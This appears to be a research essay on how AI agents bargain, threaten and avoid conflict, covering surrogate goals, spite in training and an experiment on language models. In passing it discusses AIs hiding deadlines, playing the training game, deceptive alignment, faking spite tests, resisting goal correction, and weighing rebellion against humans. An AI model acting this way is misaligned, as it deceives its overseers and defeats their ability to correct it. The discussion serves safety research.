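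Patience also affects how two sides split a deal. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of bargaining, they take turns making offers, and each round of delay multiplies the deal's value by a fraction *δ*. Suppose the proposer expects a share *σ*. A responder who refuses will be the proposer in the next round, which is worth *δσ* now. The proposer therefore offers *δσ* and keeps the rest, so *σ* = 1 − *δσ*. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains, this gives the proposer a share of 1/(1 + *δ*). With *δ* = 0.9, the proposer gets 52.6 units out of 100, and the split approaches 50:50 as both sides become more patient.

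The more patient side gets more. According to *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty* (2020), when the time between offers is very short, the two sides' shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates. If A discounts the future by 5% a year and B by 10%, A gets two thirds of the 100 units and B gets 33.3. A fight is worth only 30 to B, so B can't credibly threaten to fight instead. If A's rate were 2.5%, the formula would leave B with 20, and B could then credibly hold out for 30.

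Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected the two approaches. In one of their models the sides are pressed to agree because they dislike delay, and in the other because talks might collapse. As either pressure becomes negligible, the outcome approaches a Nash solution.

An AI's patience may come directly from its final goal. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible by December has to settle quickly, while one that cares equally about paperclips in every century can wait. If the two bargain by alternating offers, the first will usually do worse. This disadvantage gives the first AI a reason to hide its deadline or look for a different procedure, though it isn't itself a conflict.

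### How likely each side thinks it is to win

In the earlier example of two linear AIs without spite, A values the fight at 60*p* units if it thinks it will win with probability *p*. If each AI puts its own chance of winning above 83.3%, each wants more than 50 units, so no division is acceptable to both. They fight, even though each follows the rule correctly given what it believes.

The threshold depends on how the costs of fighting are distributed. In Fearon's version, both sides pay $20 whether they win or lose. A side that is certain to win therefore expects $80 from fighting, compared with only 60 units in the dispute over units. Less optimism is needed to cause a war in Fearon's version, where the bargaining range vanishes once both sides put their chances of winning above 70%.

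A lottery doesn't solve the problem. If both sides think they have a 90% chance of winning, each values the fight at 54 units and a fair toss for all 100 at only 50. A simulated conflict might solve it if both sides trust the simulation, because each would expect to win 90 units on average. They wouldn't have to agree on the odds beforehand.

Fearon considers three explanations for why the two sides might disagree this much. Leaders may be emotionally biased, the world may be so complicated that analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions, or each side may know something that the other doesn't. He thinks only the last, private information, is compatible with full rationality, following the economist John Harsanyi's argument that rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs. Robert Aumann added that such agents can't knowingly "agree to disagree". If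 A learns that B is 90% confident of winning, A should treat this as evidence that B knows something and lower its estimate of its own chances.

Language models have often failed to do this. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates between pairs drawn from ten models. After each of three speeches, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. The average bet rose from 72.9 after the first speech to 83.3 after the last, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides put their chances at 75% or more. By coincidence, 83.3% is also the point at which two linear AIs could no longer divide the 100 units.

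When Prasad and Nguyen had models debate copies of themselves and told them that their chances were exactly 50%, the average opening bet was 50. The average rose to 57.1 by the end, but the two sides never both went above 75 in the same debate. If each side put its chances at 57.1%, it would value a fight at about 34 units, which would leave plenty of room for a deal. In this case, telling the models their odds did more for the prospects of peace than a new bargaining rule could have done.

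These models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may judge their chances better. Debates also differ from fights, and the models had nothing real to lose by betting too high. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, giving themselves a 65% chance of winning on average.

More accurate beliefs can make conflict more likely. Powell points out that Britain became readier to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. It had made concessions while it thought he might be satisfied with Austria and the Sudetenland. Just before the war, it believed that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Similarly, an AI that correctly learns that its rival is very spiteful, or will break any agreement, may stop looking for a settlement.

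### Telling a threat from an offer of trade

An AI known to accept any offer that is better for it than fighting is easy to exploit. If A knows that B will take 31 units, A has little reason to offer 40. B's designer might therefore add the exception "but don't give in to threats", which B can apply only if it can recognise a threat.

Suppose A supplies B with electricity worth 20 units a year to B, and now says it will cut B off unless B pays 10. If A has spare power and would have gone on supplying it anyway, this is a threat. If the power costs A 8 units to generate and A was about to stop supplying it, this is an offer of trade that would leave B 10 units better off and A 2 units better off. A's message and B's payoffs are the same in both cases, but the *baseline*, meaning what A would have done if it couldn't ask for anything in return, is different. If B refuses and A cuts the power,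 B ends up worse off than the baseline in the first case and at the baseline in the second.

B can't observe the baseline, so it has to infer it from A's costs and motives. If B mistakes a trade for a threat, it gives up a deal worth 10 units. If it mistakes a threat for a trade, it pays for something it would have got for nothing, and A learns that such demands work. Baumann, who wanted surrogate goals that become active only under threat, suggested that detecting threats reliably with machine learning may be a critical problem for preventing the worst outcomes from AI.

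Better predictions won't always settle whether a demand is a threat, because people also use moral and legal baselines. If a treaty obliges A to supply the electricity, many would call the demand a threat even if A was about to stop supplying it anyway. In the dispute over 100 units, the baseline may depend on who already holds them. If B has held the units for years and A says it will go to war unless it gets 60, A looks like an extortionist. If A has held them and B refuses to leave without 40, B looks like one. If neither has held them, each can regard the other's demand as a threat.

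Two AIs that never give in to threats could therefore fight even though both would prefer any of a wide range of divisions to fighting. The exception doesn't refer to either AI's goal. But to apply it, each AI needs a view of what the other would otherwise have done or what each is entitled to, and their views may differ.

### Different standards of fairness

The designer could instead tell the AI to refuse unfair offers, but economists disagree about which standard of fair division is right. Three of the proposed standards use each side's gain from a deal as a fraction of the most it could have gained from any deal the other would accept. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two fractions, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes them equal, and the relative utilitarian solution maximises their sum. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) defends the relative utilitarian solution as the result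 of treating risk rationally.

All three standards treat the two sides alike. Between two linear AIs, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both recommend an even split. The relative utilitarian solution is indifferent between all the divisions from 30 to 70, because the two fractions always add up to 1. If A is linear and B is cautious, with *k* = 0.5 again, they recommend different shares for B:

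| Standard | B's share if failure leaves both with nothing | B's share if failure means a fight |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| Nash | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| Relative utilitarian | 25.0 | 37.5 |

When failure means a fight, A can appeal to a respectable standard that gives it 62.5 units, and B can appeal to one that gives it 40. Together, the claims exceed 100 units by only 2.5. If both AIs refuse anything they consider unfair, they will destroy 40 units over this difference. Under the plain rule, either would accept the other's proposal.

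In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when separately trained agents have different standards. In their simplest game, two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing.

Bach gives the higher total, 5 instead of 4. Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, 2 instead of 1. A fair coin toss between the two gives the highest product of the players' average payoffs, 4.5 (3 × 1.5) instead of 4 for either concert. So each of the three choices is best by some impartial standard.

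Fairness can still rule out some outcomes. If the players could choose between payoffs of 15 and 10 or payoffs of 1 and 11, no impartial standard would favour the second. If the original payoffs were 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, every impartial standard would recommend the coin toss. But impartial standards can disagree when the players' positions differ, which is probably the usual case among real agents.

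Stastny and colleagues trained small reinforcement learning agents on four games. Two of them, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid, had one obvious way to cooperate. The other two were a repeated Bach or Stravinsky game and a coin game in which cooperation benefited one player more. Some agents learned by anticipating how their actions would change what the other agent learned. Others had an explicit standard of fairness, played their part in the outcome it recommended, and punished opponents they caught cheating.

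The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately. In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, these pairs typically cooperated. In the bargaining games, pairs that shared a standard did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs that didn't share one did much worse. In the modified coin game, some agents mistook an opponent's attempt to be fair for cheating and punished it.

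Stastny and colleagues gave agents a list of acceptable standards instead of one. When an agent noticed that its opponent was using a different standard, it picked again from its own list. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, coordination then failed only when the two lists had no standard in common. But the flexible agents were easy to exploit. An agent willing to maximise either the total payoff or a more equal outcome always ended up with the equal one if its opponent would accept nothing else. Designers therefore have a reason to keep the list short, and if they all do, the lists may not overlap.

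This experiment is five years old, and its agents were tiny compared with today's language models. Each agent also knew the other's rewards, which should have made agreement easier than it would be in practice.

Language models showed a different weakness in later tests. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), they reached agreements easily across 160 buying and selling tasks but had trouble finding deals that were both efficient and fair. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people with agents based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The agents could earn about as much as people, but they did so by making concessions the other side was likely to accept, while people tended to insist on exchanges they considered fair.

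Models that concede so readily may avoid many fights, but the paper warns that conceding this way invites exploitation. Their developers will probably want them to bargain harder, and will then have to choose which offers they should refuse. A closer follow-up to the 2021 experiment would give language models different standards of fairness and test whether they could still reach agreements.

### A rule that takes goals and beliefs as inputs

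A defender of modular restraint can accept all these calculations. The designer can leave *k*, *s* and each side's estimate of its chances blank for the AI to fill in, as with the sorting routine. The rule's effects depend on these values, but that doesn't show that the designer needed to know them.

The designer can also add instructions for harder cases. The designer can instruct the AI to propose a binding lottery if no division suits both sides, and a simulated contest if the sides disagree about the odds. Neither instruction mentions paperclips, theorems or any other goal.

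Much of an AI's final goal does not affect how it bargains. A paperclip maximiser and a theorem prover with the same attitude to risk, the same patience, the same beliefs and no spite will bargain over the 100 units in the same way. A designer who wants to predict whether the rule will work therefore needs to know only a few features of the goal, and could estimate some of them by offering the AI gambles.

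This reply succeeds for the design of the rule, but it doesn't make the rule effective. If *s* × *t* is above 1, there is no mutually acceptable way to share the 100 units, whatever the AI is instructed to do. An instruction about threats or fairness also needs a standard. If the AI's preferences and predictions don't supply one, the designer has to choose it, and another designer may choose differently.

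*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a model to maximise reward destroyed the balance between the two sides in a negotiation game. The paper concludes that training alone can't reliably produce fair behaviour, and recommends a separate mechanism that enforces constraints while the system is running. Such a mechanism would be a kind of modular add-on, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as fair.

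The AI must also be able to use what it knows about both sides' preferences. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave language models information about what their negotiating partners wanted. The models represented these preferences accurately in their reasoning, but this didn't reliably get them better deals. They often responded to what they thought the partner valued without asking for something they themselves valued more in return. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on how much each side cared about each item. Requiring the models to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual moves look more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient. Instructing a model to find something both sides prefer would therefore achieve little if it knew both sides' preferences but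 didn't act on them.

A designer could try to control one of the inputs instead. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes giving AIs diminishing returns to resources, whatever their final goals turn out to be. In its main example, *w* dollars are worth 1 − *e*<sup>−0.01*w*</sup> to an AI, so even the whole universe can't be worth more than 1. If the AI thinks a rebellion against humans has a 50% chance of success and that humans are 51% likely to keep a promise to pay it for cooperating, it will cooperate for about $394. An AI with the same beliefs but linear utility would want more than half of the universe.

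More caution isn't always better. Forethought points out that an extremely cautious AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. The right amount of caution therefore depends on which temptations the AI will face.

Whether restraint prevents conflict also depends on what the AI believes. If the AI in the main example thought its rebellion had a 52% chance of success instead of 50%, and still put the chance that the promise would be kept at 51%, no payment would be large enough to stop it from rebelling, even though its attitude to risk would be exactly what the designer wanted.

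## Instilling restraint before the final goals are known, and whether the agent keeps it

A designer who wants an AI to be less spiteful or more cautious has to shape these traits during training, when nobody may know yet what the AI will end up wanting. For spite, Clifton and colleagues argued in 2022 that this ignorance needn't be fatal. Their argument has six premises:

1. Developers can see whether a training process rewards an AI for beating others.
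2. An AI trained to beat others tends to acquire a goal that includes frustrating whatever the others want.
3. This happens whatever else the AI comes to want.
4. Developers can remove the pressure by changing how they give rewards.
5. They can do so while training still shapes the AI's goal.
6. The resulting attitude extends to counterparts the AI never met in training.

If all six are true, developers can make spite less likely without predicting the AI's goal.

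### How training can select for spite

Clifton and colleagues imagine two AIs that each report to human overseers on the security of a vault. The overseers repeatedly keep whichever AI earns the higher reward. Suppose each AI starts with 10 points. It can improve its own report and gain 3 points, or sabotage the other's, in which case the saboteur loses 1 point and the victim loses 10. Improving the report is always better if the overseers reward each AI for its own score, but sabotage is always better if they keep only the winner. A saboteur finishes with 9 points against 3 for an AI that improves its report, and two saboteurs tie at −1.

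If two AIs receive rewards *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, the contest favours a first AI that acts as if it were maximising *r*<sub>1</sub> − *s* × *r*<sub>2</sub>, where *s* is the strength of its spite. Instead of caring about reward itself, the AI may learn to want *f*<sub>1</sub> − *s* × *f*<sub>2</sub>, where *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> are things that correlated with reward in training, such as satisfied overseers or silent alarms. The overseers can't tell what *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> will be, but they can predict that the first AI will want less of *f*<sub>2</sub>. If they stop holding the contest, they remove this incentive for spite, even if both AIs still learn to deceive them.

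Clifton and colleagues compare this with human evolution. Someone who saw how our ancestors competed and cooperated might have predicted that people would sometimes want to help or harm one another, even if they didn't predict what people would come to value. The comparison is less helpful for predicting how much spite there would be. According to Macé and colleagues, people rarely want to impose large costs on others unconditionally, but the wish to punish wrongdoers is ubiquitous.

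Training without contests can still favour spite, even if it rewards each agent only for its own score. In the version of Chicken discussed earlier, each driver gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. A spiteful agent that subtracts 0.8 times the other's payoff from its own prefers to dare whatever the other does. If the other driver knows this, it will swerve, and the spiteful agent will score 5, the highest payoff in the game.

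This works only if counterparts can see the spite. Macé and colleagues cite a result from evolutionary game theory that selection doesn't favour spiteful preferences when nobody can observe them. They suggest leaving games like Chicken out of training and replacing zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills.

An AI that learns by imitating people can pick up spite from them, for example from a demonstrator who often retaliates at their own expense. Developers could filter such examples out. Excessive punishment is harder to deal with when the threat of it deters everyone from triggering it. If two agents cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever, neither betrays the other, so training never penalises either for being too harsh. The excessive punishment appears only after deployment, when someone betrays one of them.

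To instill restraint, a designer doesn't need to know the AI's final goal, but does need to know who competes with whom during training, what each side can see, and which punishments never happen.

Experiments support the premise that training with other agents changes how an AI treats them. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), language models that started out cooperative became opportunistic under standard reinforcement learning, and could exploit even advanced commercial models. These models harmed others for gain, so the result doesn't show that training can produce spite, a willingness to harm others even when doing so lowers one's own payoff. A closer test would train models on games with a fixed total payoff and check whether they become spiteful in other settings. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* lists this experiment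 among the year's unpublished work.

### Whether the lesson carries over, and when it has to come

An AI that competes against a single rival may learn to frustrate that rival's particular goal, which would matter little once the rival was gone. It's more dangerous if the AI learns to work out what any counterpart wants and then frustrate it. Clifton and colleagues think this is more likely when an AI trains in several different environments that reward spite, because one general policy is simpler than a separate target for each. Developers who remove the reward for spite from one environment may therefore achieve little if the AI can still learn the general policy from the others.

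The timing matters because an AI may realise that it is in training and behave well only to get through it, which researchers call "playing the training game". A spiteful AI and a harmless one would then both give whatever answer earns the reward, so the reward would no longer favour the harmless one. Developers could go on improving the AI's behaviour in training without changing its goal. Some researchers expect the AI's goals to stop changing altogether once it plays the training game, while others expect them only to change more slowly.

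Macé and colleagues (2023) examined what an early influence would need in order to last, under two assumptions about training. If training is highly *path-dependent*, what an AI learns early on affects where it ends up. In their account, an AI starts with a mixture of motivations that help it earn reward. At some point these "crystallize" into a fairly coherent goal, and the AI then works out that it can best serve this goal by doing well in training. Developers who want to reduce spite in the final goal must be able to predict two things:

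- which motivations a given kind of training will produce, at least as far as spite is concerned;
- whether those motivations will lead to a more or less spiteful goal.

Suppose an AI has learned to please its overseers, gather resources and undermine its rivals. Undermining rivals might become one of its final goals, survive only as a means of gathering resources, or disappear. Macé and colleagues say they would give up on this approach if early motivations turned out to have no predictable effect on final goals. They mention Nate Soares, who has criticised the hope of shaping an AI's early motivations because how those motivations settle into a coherent goal may be highly unpredictable. They thought the debate was too undeveloped to support strong conclusions.

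If training isn't very path-dependent, the order in which an AI learns things makes little difference. Its goal depends on what the training objective rewards and which solutions are easiest for a neural network to learn. Developers could then reduce spite by choosing a less competitive objective, even one that was wrong in other ways. An AI that learned the goal "earn a high score" would be misaligned, but it would have less reason to harm others than one that learned "beat everyone else".

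This requires the AI to adopt something like the training objective as its goal, and to keep applying it as intended in new situations. It fails if networks are prone to *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI with some other goal pretends to have the intended one. An AI with almost any goal can score well that way, so the choice of objective would have little influence on how spiteful it was. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* makes the related point that scheming AIs can score as well in training as aligned ones, or better.

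Recent evidence suggests that training is at least somewhat path-dependent. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave language models documents about the values they were supposed to have, then fine-tuned the models. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. But those documents described the intended values, whereas a developer who removes contests from training hopes to influence one part of a goal that nobody has described.

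Even a measurable drop in spite could be superficial. Forethought's 2024 project list warns that fine-tuning may fix only the kinds of cases developers can test. It suggests looking for types of training that tend to produce harmless AIs without much correction. As a last resort, developers could train several models under different conditions and deploy the one that scores best on tests for spite, though the models might recognise the tests and fake their answers. Macé and colleagues weren't confident that anyone could reduce spite in a misaligned AI. They kept working on it because nothing known about alignment strongly ruled it out, and some of the measures might require few resources.

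### Why preferences might last

Macé and colleagues chose to work on preferences instead of bargaining habits because agents will generally try to preserve their preferences. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will protect its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. Suppose AI A wants as many of the 100 disputed units as possible, and could rewrite itself to be happy with 10. A judges the change by its present goal, and by that goal it would lose perhaps 40 units, so it leaves the goal alone.

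Omohundro's argument works for agents that evaluate the future by their current goals. An agent that cared only about how satisfied it would later feel might accept the change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes the worry that intelligent systems may escape their designers' control by switching to goals that are easier to achieve.

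Bargaining habits have no such protection. The filter against first strikes blocked A's most profitable plan, so A had a reason to remove it. Even a habit that the agent is content with may disappear. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* gives the example of a satisficer, an agent that approves any plan whose expected utility is high enough. It will approve of a successor that is also a satisficer, but it may just as well approve of one that maximises, since that would also produce a good enough result. An AI that accepts 35 units because 35 is enough for it could, without any change in its preferences, build a successor that fights for 60.

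The obvious remedy is to make the AI value restraint for its own sake, so that it protects its restraint as it protects everything else it values. But this makes restraint one of the AI's final goals, and a modular add-on was supposed to be something developers could attach without knowing or changing those goals. Developers can still add restraint without knowing the AI's other goals, which is a real advantage if they can't tell whether it wants paperclips or theorems. However, the AI must value restraint more than whatever it could gain by fighting, and that gain depends on its other goals.

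An agent's present goals can also give it a reason to change them. Spite can get A a better offer in the dispute over 100 units, which is also why training favours it. If A lacked spite but could rewrite itself where B could see, it might make itself spiteful. Removing spite during training would then have only a temporary effect, unless A also expected B to become spiteful in turn or disliked the thought of becoming spiteful itself.

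It's unclear how much of this applies to language models, whose preferences may not be stable enough to defend. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) noted that problems of reflective stability weren't obviously present in the models of the time. They proposed a way such problems could arise later and named unstable preferences as one risk factor.

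### Whether an agent would keep a surrogate goal

A surrogate goal is supposed to be a final goal, so an agent's tendency to preserve its goals should protect it, but Yudkowsky argued that it is an exception. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, he had independently thought of a similar device, which Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky 2017) discusses. With this device, a designer tells an AI that the worst possible event is someone writing a particular string of characters on paper. Extortionists will then threaten to write the string. If some error reverses the AI's goals, it will fill the universe with pieces of paper instead of the things people most fear.

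Yudkowsky thinks this wouldn't work, because the AI would notice that nobody would write the string if its goals didn't mention it, and would leave the string out of its successor's goals. The designer added the surrogate to protect what the AI originally valued, and the AI would have a similar reason to protect the surrogate.

Baumann's example of an agent that wants to survive and also wants to avoid platinum spheres of one exact size shows when this happens. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone will threaten the agent and carry out the threat. Suppose also that the agent counts its death as a loss of 1,000 and a sphere as an equal loss, and that threateners learn about any change it makes to its goals.

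| What the agent does | What threateners attack | Expected loss by its present goals | Expected loss by its original goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the surrogate | Spheres | 20 | 0 |
| Deletes the surrogate | Its life | 20 | 20 |
| Switches to dreading gold cubes | Cubes | 0 | 0 |

If the agent cares equally about the surrogate and its life, it gains nothing by deleting the surrogate, because threateners would target its life again. But in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda, an agent designs its successor to care slightly more about the surrogate, so that threateners prefer to target the surrogate. If a sphere counts as a loss of 1,010, the agent's expected loss is 20.2 if it keeps the surrogate and 20 if it doesn't, so it deletes the surrogate. In Yudkowsky's version, the surrogate is the worst thing that could happen, which gives the agent an even stronger reason to delete it.

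Switching to cubes is better than either, and Baumann agrees that the agent may want to replace its surrogate this way. It would then have the same reason to switch from cubes to something else. Each new surrogate would protect the agent's life as well as the spheres did, as long as threateners kept track of the changes. If they couldn't tell what the current surrogate was, they might go back to threatening to kill the agent.

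As a possible repair, Yudkowsky suggests choosing an event that, unless prevented, would happen at least once without anyone threatening it. Deleting the surrogate goal wouldn't prevent that event, so the agent would have a reason to keep caring about it and to make its successors care. The agent would also have to spend a little effort on prevention, which might help convince threateners that the goal is real. But the designer needs some knowledge of the original goal to weight the surrogate so that the agent spends only a little effort on it.

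Baumann doesn't consider the objection insurmountable. One answer he gives is that the agent could intrinsically value keeping its new goals. In the example, it would have to count any change of goals as a loss of more than 20. The designer therefore has to know roughly how much the agent expects to lose to threats, or else set the penalty very high. Baumann says it's unclear how to implement such a commitment, and that making changes impossible could rule out some that the agent would later have good reasons to make. An AI with a very high penalty would also resist developers who wanted to correct its goals.

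A surrogate goal that stays dormant until someone makes a threat might avoid part of this problem. Until then, the agent follows its original goals, and the surrogate helps protect them, so Baumann sees no incentive for the agent to remove it. Once a threat activates the surrogate, the agent could still be tempted to switch, but it would have much less time to do so.

### Keeping a policy without changing the goal

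Baumann's other answer is an updateless agent, which follows the policy that best serves its original goals across all the situations it might face. In the earlier example, Bob's agent will pay up to $250 to stop Alice's ads. Suppose she is equally likely to demand $200 or $300.

If the agent ignores threats to burn money, Alice threatens the ads. Bob loses $200 when the agent pays and an expected $250 when it refuses, or $225 on average. If the agent treats burning as seriously as ads, Alice can threaten to burn money instead. Bob still loses $200 when the agent pays but nothing when it refuses, so his average loss is $100.

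The difficulty, as before, is getting the agent to pay $200 to stop a harmless burning. Oesterheld and colleagues worry that language models may be less inclined to give in if they know that nobody would get hurt. An updateless agent pays because, if its policy were to refuse, it would have faced threats of ads instead. It doesn't want to delete any of its goals, since it has only the one it started with.

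This answer assumes that Alice can learn or predict the agent's policy and chooses her threat accordingly. If she threatens to burn money without considering how the agent will respond, paying her gains Bob nothing. The answer also assumes that the agent already reasons in an updateless way when Alice chooses. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda treats the decision to reason this way from now on as a commitment in itself. A designer who relies on updateless reasoning still has to add something to the AI's way of making decisions, though not to its goals.

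An updateless way of deciding can serve almost any goal, which makes it a better candidate for a modular add-on than a surrogate goal. But what it recommends depends on the agent's goal and beliefs. An updateless A would refrain from a surprise attack if its willingness to attack would have lost it more in earlier negotiations than the attack could gain. If B couldn't have known about that willingness, A would attack. Updatelessness can also support threats, since a policy of carrying them out may get an agent more concessions.

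Macé and colleagues see some value in giving an AI an updateless policy of punishing others, which could deter them without the AI wanting to hurt anyone. But they think such a policy may be hard to train, especially when developers have little control over what the AI becomes. These developers have the most use for a disposition that doesn't depend on the AI's goals, but they are also among the least likely to succeed in training this one. Forethought's project list proposed testing whether language models would keep surrogate goals when they modify themselves or design future systems.

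### Whether competition washes restraint out

Restraint can also disappear because the people who build and use an AI don't want it. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) considers this the main objection to working on an AI's character, meaning its stable behavioural dispositions. Companies compete for profit and public approval, and countries compete for military power, so AIs with unprofitable or inconvenient traits may lose out. Users can also instruct an AI to behave differently, jailbreak it or fine-tune a trait away. The character a developer chooses today might therefore make little difference later.

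In their reply for Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson accept that competition narrows the choice of character but argue that it still leaves a choice. The leading companies' models already have noticeably different characters. There may soon be only a few leading companies, or one, and AI may advance too fast for the market to eliminate traits that are only a slight competitive disadvantage. Suppose a restrained model and a ruthless one start with equal market shares, and the restrained one loses 2% relative to its rival with each new generation. After ten generations, it still has 45% of the market. If it loses 30% each time instead, it has less than 3%.

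How much an AI loses by showing restraint depends on the setting. If an AI negotiates thousands of contracts, its owner will quickly see what each concession cost, so competition will probably favour hard bargainers. MacAskill and Davidson note that markets put much less direct pressure on behaviour in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis. A willingness to avoid a ruinous war should therefore be easier to preserve, unless the AI carries its tough habits from everyday contracts into the crisis. Military buyers are a harder case because they may insist on AIs that don't refuse orders. MacAskill and Davidson answer that a country with a large lead in AI could be selective about its military systems.

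A renegotiation program or a well-balanced surrogate goal should survive competition better than a habit of making concessions, because neither is meant to weaken the AI's bargaining position. Reducing spite might weaken that position, and Macé and colleagues think developers will need evidence that the change doesn't make their systems much less competitive.

MacAskill and Davidson also argue that early choices can change what competition later rewards. People used to AIs with ethical commitments may be horrified by one that helps with unethical plans, while people used to obedient AIs may resent one that objects. Each generation of AIs also helps to build the next. Users may also find a trait hard to remove. In 2026, OpenAI reported that training models to show beneficial traits made them harder to steer towards harm with hostile prompts or fine-tuning.

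MacAskill and Davidson expect character to matter most before superintelligence, but they think some values might carry over even to an AI that escaped human control. If they do, a developer's written description of how an AI should behave could be worth getting right even if the AI never fully complied with it. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* explores this possibility.

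Persistence is useful only if the disposition is good. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* predicts that the behaviour developers choose for today's language models will strongly influence that of much more powerful ones, and warns that rules written for weaker systems may suit their successors badly. A customer service agent with a rule never to give in to threats may save its owner some refunds. If an AI that negotiates for a nuclear power inherits the same rule, and its counterpart has it too, neither will be able to back down.

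## An experiment attaching a bargaining rule to language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals in language models. They aimed for concession equivalence, meaning that a model should respond to a threat to burn money as it would to an equally severe threat to hurt its user, and otherwise behave as before. The experiment is therefore a fairly direct test of whether developers can attach a bargaining rule to an agent that already has its own way of bargaining.

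### Threats, bonfires and pineapple pizzas

The researchers used 101 scenarios, each with three versions of a threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to buy an expensive listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, at a stated cost to itself. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. In the third version, it threatens to do something pointless, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them.

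Before adding a surrogate goal, the researchers had to get the models to bargain in a way worth preserving. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial because they already responded the same way to threats of bonfires and threats of rumours. Other models, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that truly pointless threats are rare in the text that models learn from. For example, if a character in a story threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves, the other character probably has a reason to want to stop it.

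The researchers wrote a long prompt telling each model to act only for its user's benefit, maximise expected utility, give in to highly effective threats and ignore harmless ones. The prompt included examples of both kinds of threat. With this prompt, the models' responses to ordinary threats varied enough between scenarios to make a useful target.

To measure success, the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and counted how often the model gave in. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the probability that the original model gives in to the ordinary threat, and *p*<sub>1</sub> the probability that the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The score is the average of

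(*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>)²

over all the scenarios, so a perfect method scores zero.

Chance makes this harder to measure. Even if both probabilities are exactly one half, two batches of 20 answers will usually differ, and the squared difference between their observed proportions will average 0.025, as if the method were off by 16 percentage points. The researchers estimated this noise from the spread of the answers and subtracted it. The corrected estimate is right on average but can be slightly negative for a method that works very well.

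A true score of 0.001 corresponds to a typical error of about 3 percentage points. But an error of 32 points in one scenario and none in the other hundred would produce the same score. A real threatener chooses its threats, so it might look for the one scenario where the agent gives in too easily.

### Telling, training and translating

The simplest method adds instructions to the model's prompt. They explain what a surrogate goal is and tell the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 of its own money the same as the threatener spending $1,000 on harming the user, but to ignore the surrogate goal completely in all other cases. About twenty short examples show what counts as a surrogate threat. For instance, "I'll burn my money if you don't do as I say" counts, but "My mail containing $1000 is on fire" does not.

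The researchers decided against including sample answers to surrogate threats. A model that gives in to an ordinary threat a quarter of the time should also give in to the matching surrogate threat a quarter of the time, and a single example can't show that probability. The right probability also differs between models, so a set of examples that was right for one model could be wrong for another.

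The second method is fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model. In April 2024, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 of the scenarios and kept the other 32 for testing. They tried three sources of training answers:

- GPT-3.5's own answers to the ordinary threats, which they reused as its answers to the surrogate threats;
- GPT-4's answers to the ordinary threats, reused in the same way;
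- GPT-4's answers to the surrogate threats, with the surrogate goal instructions in its prompt.

GPT-4 gives in at different rates from GPT-3.5, so for the second and third sources the researchers discarded surplus answers to match GPT-3.5's proportions. In all three cases they also trained the model to keep its old responses to ordinary threats and to refuse pointless ones.

From the first two sources, the model oddly learns to answer a threat to burn money with reasoning about rumours or hostile ads, without any mention of surrogate goals. Even so, GPT-3.5 did better across the measures when it was trained on its own answers to ordinary threats than when it was trained on GPT-4's answers to the same threats.

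The third method leaves the model as it is and builds a *scaffold* around it, meaning a program that calls the model several times with different prompts. The scaffold has three steps:

1. **Detection.** A model checks whether the text contains a coercive threat, whether the threat is to burn banknotes, and whether the banknotes belong to the threatener.
2. **Translation.** If so, a model rewrites the text, replacing the burning with a more ordinary threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. Everything else stays the same, including any evidence that the threatener is bluffing.
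3. **Response.** The model reads the rewritten text in a fresh context, with its usual prompt, and decides whether to give in.

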